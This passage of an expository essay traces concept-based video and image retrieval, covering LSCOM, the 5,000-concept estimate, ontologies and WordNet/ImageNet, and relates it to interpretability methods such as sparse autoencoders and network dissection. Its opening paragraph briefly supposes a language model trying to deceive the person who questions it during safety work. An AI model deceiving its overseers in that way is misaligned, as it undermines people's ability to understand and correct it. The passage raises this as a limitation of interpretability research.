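*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes conversations in which a language model helps a person understand it, working out what that person already knows and adapting its explanations accordingly. PicHunter used a much simpler model of the user for a similar purpose, interpreting each response in light of how people choose. The paper argues for a research direction and doesn't yet show that such conversations give people a more accurate understanding of the model. The approach also depends on the model cooperating, and Kim, Hewitt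 and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model may be trying to deceive the person asking.

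## How many named concepts would be enough?

A flamingo detector would have made the secretary's search with PicHunter much easier. In the early 2000s, many researchers turned to concept detectors, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples to score whether a named concept is present. They hoped that with enough detectors, a system could translate almost any request into concepts it already recognised.

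Most of this work concerned video. Snoek and Worring (2009) describe the usual procedure in *Concept-Based Video Retrieval*. A program cuts the video into shots, which are continuous pieces of filming, and represents each shot by one frame, typically the middle one. It computes low-level features from that frame, and each detector uses them to estimate the probability that its concept is present. The result is a large table of probabilities with a row for each shot and a column for each concept.

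A search then only has to choose some columns and combine them. *Assessing Concept Selection for Video Retrieval* (Huurnink, Hofmann and de Rijke, 2008) uses the example of a request for shots of something on fire. The system gives "smoke" a weight of 0.423, "emergency vehicles" 0.279 and "explosion fire" 0.275. If the detectors give a shot probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for these concepts, its weighted total is about 0.63. A shot of an ambulance with probabilities of 0.3, 0.95 and 0.1 has a total of about 0.42, so it ranks lower.

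The first detectors each used hand-written rules for one concept, such as sunsets or news presenters. Nobody could write rules for every concept, so researchers switched to a single learning method that they could apply to any concept with enough labelled examples. Snoek and Worring restricted "concept" to things that people can observe and describe objectively, which included windmills but excluded "romantic" and "hilarious". In terms of Hare and colleagues' levels, the detectors addressed the lower gap, between descriptors and labels, but not most of the upper gap.

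### Choosing the words

A system's concept lexicon is the fixed list of concepts for which it has detectors. In 2006, the MediaMill group at the University of Amsterdam published one with 101 concepts. *Learned Lexicon-Driven Interactive Video Retrieval* called this size unprecedented and tested the detectors on 85 hours of international broadcast news. The test came from TRECVID, an annual benchmark in which research groups search the same videos for the same topics.

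LSCOM (Large Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia) aimed for about 1,000 concepts. A US government office paid for it, and the people choosing the concepts included intelligence analysts, ontology specialists and video researchers. They assessed whether each concept would be useful, whether a person could see it, and whether a machine could plausibly detect it (Kennedy, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2006, *LSCOM Lexicon Definitions and Annotations*). They initially selected 834. Students then labelled 449 of these as present or absent in each of 61,901 short news clips.

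A smaller LSCOM list of 39 concepts had drawn partly on what people searched for. Its designers started from 26,377 nouns in the BBC's query logs from late 1998. They also looked at earlier TRECVID topics and tried to cover different kinds of content, such as people, places, objects and events.

The full list needed very specific definitions. "Handshaking" excludes hugging and holding hands. "Hospital" appears twice, once for the outside of the building and once for scenes inside it. Someone typing "hospital" would have to know which entry to use, or use both.

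*To Search or To Label?* puts the labelling of nearly 450 concepts in 62,000 frames at 60,000 hours of work, or about eight seconds per concept per frame. At the same rate, labelling 5,000 concepts in those frames would take roughly 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people.

Detectors still had to be trained from the labels, and some concepts were too rare to train on. Columbia University released Columbia374, a set of detectors for 374 of the LSCOM concepts. In *Are Concept Detector Lexicons Effective for Video Search?*, Snoek and Worring at Amsterdam combined the MediaMill and LSCOM lists, required at least 30 positive examples of each concept, and ended up with 363 concepts.

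### The case for 5,000

In *How many high-level concepts will fill the semantic gap*, Hauptmann, Yan and Lin (2007) gave the best-known answer to how many concepts a system needs. They didn't have thousands of detectors, so they simulated them. They took people's labels for 300 LSCOM concepts in the TRECVID news collection, added errors to imitate detectors of varying quality, and measured how well a system could answer queries using the resulting labels.

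*Simulating the future of concept-based video retrieval under improved detector performance* (Aly, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2011) describes how Hauptmann and colleagues imitated imperfect detectors. Each concept had a value of 1 in shots where it was present and −1 where it was absent. Hauptmann and colleagues flipped these values at random until each imitation detector reached a chosen break-even point, where precision equals recall. If 100 shots contain a boat and the break-even point is 0.10, the detector marks 100 shots as containing boats, but only 10 of them do.

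They then gave each shot d a score for each query q:

score of d for q = w₁f₁(d) + w₂f₂(d) + … + wₙfₙ(d)

Here fᵢ(d) is the value of concept i in the shot, after any flips, and wᵢ is how much that concept counts for the query. An optimisation program used the correct answers to choose the weights that gave the highest average precision. Since a real system wouldn't have those answers, Hauptmann and colleagues assumed it would achieve half of the best possible score.

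Even inaccurate detectors gave good results when there were enough of them. Hauptmann and colleagues extrapolated from 300 concepts and concluded that fewer than 5,000, each detected with a mean average precision of only 10 percent, would probably make searching broadcast news about as accurate as searching text on the web. They also found evidence that it should be possible to come up with enough new and useful concepts.

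This result was encouraging because 10 percent was within reach. Aly and colleagues put the mean average precision of the best TRECVID detectors at about 0.16. Researchers would not have to solve object recognition first, because using several thousand detectors could compensate for their mediocre quality.

### Would the errors cancel?

That hope depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Suppose each detector's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two detectors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of n detectors is then

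σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and the typical size of the average error falls to 5.8 percent of a single detector's with 300 detectors and to 1.4 percent with 5,000. If the correlation is 0.1, the figures are 32.1 percent and 31.7 percent, so the extra 4,700 detectors barely reduce the error. The 0.1 is illustrative rather than measured, but there is good reason to expect real detectors to make the same mistakes. Snoek and Worring gave all 363 of theirs the same 120 numbers describing the colour and texture of a frame. If those numbers were misleading for one concept, they could easily mislead for several others.

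Aly and colleagues objected to two other parts of the error model. It gave every detector the same accuracy, and it reduced each detector's output to a yes or no, although real search systems used the detectors' confidence. In their own simulation, they drew each confidence score from one bell curve if the concept was present and from another if it was absent. They simulated better detectors by moving the two curves further apart.

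With about 100 concepts and a realistic way of choosing among them, the detectors needed a mean average precision of at least 0.60 for searches to reach 0.20, which Aly and colleagues considered good enough for practical use. Hauptmann and colleagues' figure of 10 percent assumed thousands of concepts, so this result does not directly contradict it. Aly and colleagues also treated the detectors' errors as independent, and in a check against real detectors their simulation gave a search score of 0.06 when the real score was 0.10. Still, 0.60 was nearly four times the precision of the best detectors.

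They found that the average quality of the detectors didn't determine the quality of the search, either. Two sets of simulated detectors both had a mean average precision of 0.16, but one produced a search score of 0.07 and the other 0.02. The worse set had more widely spread scores for shots that contained the concept, so it gave more of those shots very low scores. A requirement of "10 percent" therefore leaves out an important factor, the spread of these scores.

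### What real detectors added

In 2007, Snoek and Worring tested real detectors on 24 TRECVID topics. For each topic, they used the correct answers to pick the single detector that gave the best results. They picked from random sets of 10 detectors, then 20, and so on up to all 363. The median score was 0.008 with 10 detectors and 0.047 with 60. With all 363 it was 0.087, which was competitive with the best video search systems of the time.

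So more detectors did help, but each of the first 60 contributed about six times as much as each of the rest. Three sports topics (tennis, basketball and football) also accounted for 61 percent of the combined score over all the topics, while the other 21 topics averaged only 0.038.

Choosing the best detector after seeing the scores exaggerates how much adding detectors helps. An extra detector can never lower the score, because the experimenter can ignore it, and a useless one will occasionally do well by luck. The best detector for an aeroplane taking off was "classroom", slightly ahead of "helicopters". For palm trees it was "weapons", which nobody searching for a palm tree would have picked.

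Adding concepts also means adding rarer ones. Lin and Hauptmann, in *Which Thousand Words Are Worth a Picture?*, studied 1,068 concepts that people had used to label 62 hours of American television. An annotator watching from the beginning would see the concepts that account for 90 percent of all the labels within about 45 minutes. But nine out of ten concepts appeared in fewer than 100 of the 48,098 shots, which made it hard to train detectors for them.

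The rare concepts also helped fewer searches. "Outdoors" appeared in 3,853 shots and was useful for 18 of the 20 search topics, sometimes only because it ruled shots out. "Mug" appeared in three shots and helped with one topic, finding a mug or cup of coffee, but it was very useful there. Leaving "mug" out of a lexicon therefore lowers average performance only slightly, even though it makes mugs much harder to find.

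Results from Aly and colleagues indicate how well a longer list could do at best. With perfect detectors and weights chosen in hindsight, their strongest method overall scored 0.35 with 101 concepts and 0.39 with 374. Nearly four times as many concepts raised the score by about 11%. These two results can't rule out a large gain before 5,000 concepts, but they don't suggest one.

### Finding the right entry

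A lexicon could contain every concept a user needs and still be hard to use, because each query requires choosing the right entries. In *Semantic Concept-Based Query Expansion and Re-ranking for Multimedia Retrieval*, Natsev, Haubold and colleagues compared ways to choose them. A system can match the query's words to the concepts' names or descriptions, run the detectors on example pictures supplied by the user, or do a first search and find which concepts are common in the top results.

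Huurnink and colleagues separated the problem of choosing concepts from the problem of detecting them. They used 450 concepts labeled by people, so every concept was in effect detected perfectly. Two small groups of undergraduates chose from flash cards the concepts they thought would help with each topic. Huurnink and colleagues also selected concepts by computer, using half of the video collection to find which ones were associated with the relevant shots. They tested both selections on the other half, along with two automatic methods that used only the query.

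| How the concepts were chosen | Mean average precision with perfect detection |
|---|---|
| From labelled shots already known to be relevant | 0.204 |
| By the students | 0.056 |
| By matching the query to concept descriptions | 0.043 |
| By finding related words in a lexical database | 0.015 |

Even with the whole list of concepts and perfect detectors, the students reached only about 27 percent of the data-driven selection's score. Matching descriptions reached 21 percent. Hauptmann and colleagues' assumption of 50 percent of the best possible score now looks generous, especially since the data-driven selection's score of 0.204 was probably below the best possible. Huurnink and colleagues gave all the chosen concepts equal weight.

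The two groups of students picked the same best concept for 80 percent of the topics they shared, so they weren't choosing carelessly. For palm trees, they chose sensible entries such as "beach", "tree" and "tropical settings". The data-driven selection produced "weapons", "shooting" and "soldiers", because much of the news footage with palm trees came from armed conflicts in tropical countries. The students didn't know what else tended to be on screen with palm trees in November 2004. But when the lexicon had an entry that matched the topic exactly, such as "Tony Blair", the students' short list did better than the computer's long one.

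In *Can High-Level Concepts Fill the Semantic Gap in Video Retrieval?* (2007), an extended version of the original study, Hauptmann, Yan and colleagues also found that people in their user study could not predict which concepts would help their query. The data-driven selection doesn't solve this for a new search, because it needs shots that someone has already judged relevant.

A longer lexicon can make it harder to choose the right concepts. When Aly and colleagues used a realistic selection method, all four of their search methods did worse with 374 concepts than with 101. They thought this was probably because a larger lexicon offers more opportunities to pick a poor concept or give it the wrong weight. The extrapolation to 5,000 leaves out this effect, because it assumes the loss from imperfect choices stays at half however large the lexicon becomes.

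### Fifty thousand concepts

Broadcast news is a fairly narrow domain, in which the same studios, politicians and kinds of event recur. *To Search or To Label?* warned that detectors trained on labels from one domain were unlikely to work in another. From 2016, TRECVID tested searches of internet video using full descriptions, such as "a woman sitting on the floor".

Ueki, Hirakawa and colleagues (2017), a team from Waseda and Meisei universities in Japan, used a bank of more than 50,000 concepts in *Waseda_Meisei at TRECVID 2017*, ten times the number that Hauptmann and colleagues had thought sufficient. They identified ambiguous words as the main problem when the system chose concepts automatically. In 2019, with people helping to formulate the queries, the team's concept-based search had a mean average precision of 0.152. That was the best result among systems with human help that year,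 but it was still far from solving the task.

Even then, the team needed its huge bank just to cover more of the words in people's queries. *Dual Encoding for Video Retrieval by Text* (2020) also noted that a few selected concepts cannot describe a sequence of events well. For example, the concepts "dog", "man" and "bite" don't show who bit whom. *Interpretable Embedding for Ad-hoc Video Search* (2024) still described selecting concepts automatically as highly difficult. By then, systems that compared whole sentences with whole videos had overtaken those that relied on named concepts.

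None of these results tests the original prediction exactly, because none came from running thousands of detectors on broadcast news. Internet video is more varied than news, and the later queries were more complicated. But the prediction also assumed that errors would be independent and that choosing concepts would reduce the achievable score by only half, and both assumptions were doubtful for news too.

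### A vocabulary that nobody has to label

A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of entries, so researchers can have millions without paying anyone for 60,000 hours of labelling. It rewrites an activation x in two steps. First, an encoder calculates a value for each latent:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

E and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Then a decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction in activation space and adds up the results:

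x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here dᵢ is the direction for latent i, c is a constant vector, and m is the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make x̂ close to x while using few latents. A common way to do this is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises a large sum of the values. The directions are held at length 1 so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by lengthening them. An alternative drops the penalty, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

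In a small example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6). The encoder measures how far an activation extends in each direction and keeps only the largest value. For the activation (4, 3), the values are 4, 3 and 5, so the autoencoder keeps C and reconstructs the activation exactly as 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). For (4, 1), the values are 4, 1 and 3.8, so it keeps A and produces (4, 0), with a squared error of 1. A fourth direction, D = (0.97, 0.24), would remove nearly all of that error.

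This shows why bigger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. It also shows that adding an entry can change what an existing entry does, because A no longer responds to (4, 1) once D is available. LSCOM didn't have this complication, since adding "mug" to a concept lexicon does not alter the detector for "parade".

### What the larger dictionaries covered

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations. The researchers found latents for many things, including famous landmarks and errors in computer code.

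The vocabulary is smaller than the nominal dictionary sizes. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a large sample of text, which leaves roughly 12 million that were.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Concepts that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to have their own latents. The researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with around a billion active latents. The problem in video was different, because rare concepts had too few labelled examples, but in both cases a longer list mostly adds increasingly rare concepts.

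Larger dictionaries also divided concepts that smaller ones already had, which is called latent splitting. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting can be useful if someone wants to distinguish the city's weather from its politics, but it means that the number of latents is not the number of concepts.

Absorption is more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. They found some that seemed to do so but missed certain words for no apparent reason. A latent for "starts with S" might not respond to "short", because another latent for the word "short" also carried information about its first letter. The sparsity rule encourages this because it penalizes one active latent less than two. In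 the small example, if A means "red" and B means "round", the activation (4, 3) is strongly red, but A is zero because C is active instead.

Someone who relied on the latent for "red" would therefore miss red things without warning. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they examined, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, have small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. This keeps general concepts in the small dictionaries and reduces absorption considerably, but makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

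### Is there a correct dictionary?

A dictionary's entries also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model, only about 30 percent of latents were shared between runs. Latents that appear in only one run aren't necessarily wrong, since there may be several reasonable ways to divide up the same activations. But if a latent is missing from one dictionary, that is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

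Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries were approaching a single correct set of units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others could only replace existing latents, because they represented the same information differently.

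They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents, and many of these split into parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to scientists, Germany and famous people. The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the larger ones contained entries that were not basic units. Leask and colleagues recommended choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. That is sensible advice, but it means giving up on finding a size at which the list is complete.

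Finding an entry is also still a problem. At one second per description, reading about the 12 million active latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary would take more than 3,000 hours. Researchers can instead search the descriptions by keyword, or give the network examples of a concept and see which latents activate. These correspond to two of the methods that Natsev and colleagues compared for concept detectors.

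The results from Huurnink and colleagues are a useful guide here, though only by analogy. Their perfect detectors left no doubt about whether a concept was present, and anyone can likewise recompute a latent's value exactly. Choosing entries from data worked nearly five times as well as matching their descriptions, which suggests testing latents on examples rather than trusting their names. Choosing from data also resulted in "weapons" being used for palm trees, so the examples need to include palm trees in peaceful places. Because of splitting and absorption, a researcher may need to find eleven latents for San Francisco rather than one. They may also have to start again after retraining the autoencoder.

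## Could an ontology supply the meaning that labels left out?

Even perfect labels don't record how the things in a picture relate to each other or what is happening. Some researchers tried to write down the missing knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of a domain's concepts and relations that people working in it can share. Hare and colleagues called this attacking the gap from above, since researchers were already using annotation programs on the lower half.

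An ontology contains classes, such as "police officer" and "person", and relations, such as "is a kind of" and "stands in". It can also list particular members of a class, such as a named street. A program called a reasoner derives new statements from those in the ontology. If the ontology states that every police officer is a person, the reasoner can infer that a photograph labelled only "police officer" shows a person, so a search for people will return it. A flat list of concepts doesn't support this inference because it contains no relations.

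### Inferring a demonstration

Suppose detectors find "police", "students" and "street" in a photograph, and the ontology contains this rule:

police and students in the same street → demonstration

The reasoner infers that the photograph shows a demonstration. If the ontology also classes demonstrations as public events, a search for "public event" will return the photograph too, although the system has no detector for either concept. This helps bridge the upper gap between a list of objects and what is going on in the photograph.

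The rule has exceptions. Police officers sometimes teach students about road safety, and many demonstrations involve no students. The rule's author could add conditions, such as a crowd, placards, or police facing the students. Each condition would make the rule more precise but would also need another detector. "Facing" is also a relation between people rather than an object in the picture.

Every extra detector also adds its own mistakes. If each detector is correct 80 percent of the time, whether or not its concept is present, and their mistakes are independent, all three are correct for only 51 percent of pictures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With five detectors, the figure falls to 33 percent.

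False alarms cause even more trouble, because demonstrations are rare. Suppose that, of 10,000 photographs, 10 show police and students in a street, 500 show police in a street without students, and the rest show none of the three. The rule would find about 5 of the 10. It would also pick out 64 of the 500 and about 76 of the rest, where all three detectors would have to be wrong at once. Only one result in 28 would be correct, even if the rule itself had no exceptions.

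Real detectors may make their mistakes on the same pictures. If all three were always right or wrong together, they would be right 80 percent of the time, and the rule would find 8 of the 10 demonstrations. But it would also pick out about 1,900 of the photographs that show none of the three things the detectors look for, instead of 76. A system can pass probabilities to the reasoner instead of yes-or-no answers, which keeps track of the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

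The alternative is to train a detector for "demonstration" directly. This requires labelled examples but no hand-written rule, and only one detector can make errors. Rules make most sense for events with too few examples to train on.

### Who writes the descriptions?

One way to avoid unreliable detectors was to have people describe the pictures. In *Ontology-Based Photo Annotation*, Schreiber, Dubbeldam and colleagues (2001) worked with photographs of apes, aiming to help magazine editors and others find photographs for a particular purpose. Annotators filled in a structured description using terms from an ontology, instead of typing whatever keywords came to mind. The structure can record which animal is doing what, and the ontology links a specific term such as "orangutan" to a general one such as "ape".

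This moves the work from training detectors to describing pictures. In *A Mini-experiment in Semantic Annotation*, Schreiber, Blok and colleagues asked people to index photographs of Windsor chairs, a type of antique furniture. The software clearly helped, but the results suggested that indexers needed some knowledge of the subject. An ontology can supply the correct names for the parts of a chair, but the indexer still has to recognise the parts.

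Someone also has to write the ontology. In *Semantic Annotation of Image Collections*, Hollink, Schreiber and colleagues (2003) saved some of this work by reusing four existing vocabularies to describe art images: the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a list of artists' names, Iconclass (a classification of subjects in art), and WordNet (a large database that groups English words by meaning). They then had to link these vocabularies, which different people had designed for different purposes.

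The MIAKT project (Medical Imaging and Advanced Knowledge Technologies) applied the approach to breast cancer screening. *Living with the Semantic Gap* (Kalfoglou, Dasmahapatra and colleagues, 2006) describes an ontology with a separate module for each imaging method, such as x-ray, MRI and ultrasound. Each module covered visible features, diagnoses, and how the image was made. Specialists could outline a suspicious region and attach terms to it, and a reasoner could classify their queries. The system also linked the images to case notes.

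Breast screening was a good test of the idea because it is a narrow domain with trained users and an established vocabulary. Kalfoglou and colleagues concluded that the semantic gap persisted even there, because experts inevitably interpret the same image differently. A technician may look at the size and brightness of a region, while a radiologist considers what all the regions mean together.

Sometimes they merged the interpretations into one representation. When the differences mattered, they kept the interpretations separate and used software to find corresponding terms. When they tried such software on two large medical vocabularies, combining several matching programs improved the results. But matching requires an existing formal description of the full meaning, and producing that description was the hard part of closing the upper gap.

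Experts sometimes need to know how an image was produced before they can interpret it, but adding this information made the ontology more complicated. MIAKT's designers had to trade accuracy against complexity. They gave no figures for how much the ontology improved searches or diagnoses, so MIAKT is better evidence that such a system could be built than that it worked well.

The Sculpteur project took its information from museum records instead. According to Hare and colleagues, it mapped the records to an ontology based on a standard model for museum information, so that people could browse a collection by meaning. Separate programs compared the images. This division was sensible because a record can include facts that no image analysis could recover, such as who made an object. However, the ontology only organised meaning that curators had already written down, and did not extract any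 from the images.

Medical image retrieval had made little progress into routine care or research by the time of *Ontology of gaps in content-based image retrieval* (2009). That paper observed that people often blamed the semantic gap "without supporting analysis". Hospitals may have had other reasons for not adopting the systems, so the lack of use doesn't show that ontologies failed.

### Do related words look alike?

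Another worry was that hierarchies of words might have little to do with how things look. WordNet records which nouns are kinds of other nouns, and its designers built it to study language, so the things named by neighbouring entries would not necessarily look similar.

Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, trained and tested classifiers on 9 million photographs from 10,184 WordNet categories. The classifiers' mistakes matched WordNet's hierarchy surprisingly well. The classifiers mostly confused animals with other animals and artefacts with other artefacts, and their mistakes formed similar clusters within smaller branches.

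They also measured how far apart two categories are in WordNet by finding the most specific category that includes both and counting the levels in the longest path below it. By this measure, a sailboat is at distance 6 from any aircraft. Sets of categories that were closer together were harder to classify. Accuracy was more than three times as high on 200 randomly chosen categories as on 134 kinds of fungus, even though choosing among fewer categories should be easier.

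The hierarchy also helped make mistakes less serious. Deng and colleagues assigned a larger penalty to confusing distant categories and had the classifier choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. For one photograph of a whipsnake, the answer changed from "sundial" to "ribbon snake", which is still wrong but much more useful to somebody looking for snakes. Despite these promising results, most researchers later stopped using measures based on the hierarchy.

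Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, confirmed the relationship with a different measure of distance:

distance between S and T = 2 log p(A) − log p(S) − log p(T)

Here p is the share of all images that belong to a category, and A is the most specific category containing both S and T. If S and T each contain 1 percent of the images and A contains 10 percent, the distance is 4.6, using natural logarithms. If A contains 50 percent, it is 7.8. Two categories are therefore far apart when only a very broad category includes both. In a collection of more than 9 million images, average visual distance rose steadily with this measure.

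Averages can hide many exceptions. Deng and colleagues noted that WordNet puts tuna the fish and tuna the food in distant branches. Pineapples, mangoes and kiwis are all direct members of "edible fruit", but differ in colour, texture and shape. Zebras and striped fabric both have stripes, but the hierarchy doesn't record this. Deselaers and Ferrari found the greatest variety in appearance among man-made things defined by their function, such as grates.

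They also tested whether the hierarchy could help a program decide if two pictures show the same kind of object. One version found the 400 ImageNet images most similar to each picture and compared their categories. Another compared those categories using the WordNet distance above. The score is the chance that a pair from the same category gets a smaller distance than a pair from different categories, so guessing scores 50 percent.

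| How the program compared two pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| Visual features alone | 67.4% |
| Category labels of similar images | 74.7% |
| WordNet distances between those labels | 63.8% |

The labels clearly improved on visual features, but adding the WordNet distances made the program worse than it had been without labels. This was one test on 1,020 pictures, and a different way of using the hierarchy might have worked better. Still, a hierarchy can agree with visual similarity on average and be a poor guide to individual pairs of pictures.

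Giunchiglia, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) argued that this problem is inherent in verbal definitions. WordNet-style definitions may separate daisies by habitat or botanical family, but most people couldn't use those definitions to sort photographs of daisies and would probably group the photographs by colour. The same visual group can also correspond to several words. For example, a distant figure may be a person, a man, and a friend called Karl.

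The proposed solution lets a program form its own groups from visual input. A person then corrects the hierarchy by indicating what things have in common and how they differ, instead of naming them. The preliminary experiments covered only two-level hierarchies, but the approach takes into account the need to reconcile two hierarchies.

### WordNet's greatest success

WordNet had far more influence as a plan for collecting pictures than as a source of rules about them. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built *ImageNet* to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. The first version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, 147 of them for dogs.

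WordNet's hierarchy helped at several stages. To find pictures of whippets, the researchers searched for WordNet's synonyms and added words from broader categories, as in "whippet dog". They also translated the searches into other languages. Only about 10 percent of web image results were correct, so they paid people to check the images against WordNet's definitions. Harder categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat" because people agreed less about them. In a sample of 80 categories at each level of the hierarchy, an average of 99.7 percent of the images were correct.

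WordNet fixed the meaning of each label before anyone looked for pictures, which gave researchers a common list and a way to expand it. ImageNet became one of the most influential datasets in computer vision, and the networks trained on it later changed image retrieval. But the researchers used people to connect the words to pictures, because WordNet didn't make that connection by itself.

The ontology also supplied categories that were unsuitable for an image dataset. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) judged 1,593 of ImageNet's 2,832 categories for people unsafe, because the words were offensive or could cause offence when applied to someone in a photograph. They considered only 158 of the remaining 1,239 to be visual. A photograph generally can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example. They planned to remove the unsafe categories and recommended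 training only on the 158 that were both safe and visual.

The original team had removed entries that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive entries remained. Yang and colleagues traced the problem partly to WordNet's age and partly to the attempt to illustrate every entry. The problem was easy to miss in everyday use because the most commonly used part of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, contained only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. "Student", in the demonstration rule, raises a similar difficulty, since a student without a uniform may look like anyone else of the same age.

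### Naming the units of a network

Interpretability researchers have also used outside vocabularies. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the units of image networks with about 1,200 concepts that people had labelled in photographs, mostly by outlining the relevant pixels. The concepts included objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

Each unit they studied produces a map of values showing how strongly it responds to different parts of a picture. For each unit, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold that only 0.5 percent of its values exceeded across the whole collection. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions people had labelled:

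overlap = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

They counted pixels across all the pictures together. They named each unit after the concept with the highest overlap score, as long as that score was above 0.04.

That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 3,000, and they share 200. The overlap is 200 ÷ 3,800, or about 0.05, so the unit could receive the concept's name even though 80 percent of the area of its regions lies outside the concept. But the score penalizes concepts that cover a large area. If sky filled 10 percent of all pixels, a unit that responded only to sky could score at most 0.05, because its regions cover 0.5 percent.

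The names come from the researchers' list. A unit that responds to the curve of a flamingo's neck can only be called "bird", "pink" or whatever else on the list fits best. But Bau and colleagues had good evidence that some of the match came from the network. When they rotated a layer's activations at random, which preserves the information but spreads it differently across the units, far fewer concepts matched individual units. Rotation shouldn't have made a difference if any set of units would have matched the list equally well.

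### Adding "and", "or" and "not"

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed more complicated names. Its program started with the best single concepts and repeatedly joined them to others with "and", "or" and "and not", keeping the formulas with the highest overlap. It described one unit as "(water or river) and not blue". Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average overlap in the image network from 0.059 to 0.099.

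Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still keep the short one if no longer one scores better. Even with ten concepts, most of the combined area lay outside the overlap. But the formulas could reveal things that single names missed. One unit, for example, matched a long series of sports grounds joined by "or". This may be a coherent concept for which the label set had no general name, and a hierarchy containing "sports ground" could have described it more simply.

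The "or" in such a formula shows only that the formula fits the unit's responses, not that the network performs a logical operation. For some units, Mu and Andreas went further by pasting objects into photographs, and the network gave the wrong answers that the formulas had led them to expect. These hand-made examples suggest that the network used what some of the formulas described, but they can't support every formula that the search produced.

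The method gave less reassuring results for a language network that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Some of its units matched shallow cues, such as particular words in the second sentence. Units with clearer descriptions tended to be active when the image network's answers were accurate, but when the language network's answers were less accurate. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit is doing something sensible.

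### Two million classes from Wikipedia

Concept induction uses an ontology more directly. Given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, it looks for a description that can be inferred for all the positives and none of the negatives. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge* (Dalal, 2024) applied it to 64 units of a scene-classification network. The background knowledge was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

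Images that produced more than 80 percent of a unit's maximum response were the positives, and those that produced less than 20 percent were the negatives. People had already labelled the objects in these images. Dalal linked an object to the hierarchy when its label exactly matched the name of a class, and a program then searched for classes that separated the positives from the negatives.

In practice, the vocabulary was smaller than the 2 million classes suggest, because the search could reach a class only through an object that somebody had labelled or through the hierarchy's links from that object. If no one had labelled the graffiti on a wall, having an entry for graffiti in the hierarchy wouldn't help the search find it.

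To check the results, Dalal collected new pictures from Google Images for each proposed name. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its pictures activated the unit. "Cross walk" did well, with 89 percent of its pictures activating the unit, compared with 29 percent of other pictures. "Building" also reached 89 percent, but 72 percent of the pictures retrieved for other names activated that unit too. The rule still confirmed "building" because it considered only the pictures retrieved for that name.

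A second test on unused pictures did compare the strength of the responses. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed names passed, but "building" failed. The language model GPT-4, given the image labels but not the Wikipedia hierarchy, produced 27 confirmed names, and 25 of them passed. Dalal judged concept induction better than the alternatives, but these counts don't clearly favour it. Formal reasoning makes it easier to trace where a name came from, but in this experiment the ontology wasn't necessary for finding names that passed.

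### Is there a hierarchy inside the network?

Researchers can try to extract a hierarchy from a network instead of giving it one. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues measured which units of an image network tended to be active together. They used these associations to place the network's output classes in a space, then repeatedly merged the nearest groups until they had a tree.

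The tree had no names, so they took those from WordNet. They scored how well each WordNet category matched each group:

score = 2 × members they share ÷ (size of the group + size of the category)

If a group has 10 members, the category "dog" has 12, and they share 8, the score is 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73. The researchers chose the assignment with the best total score and removed any unmatched groups and categories. They then compared the resulting tree with WordNet's.

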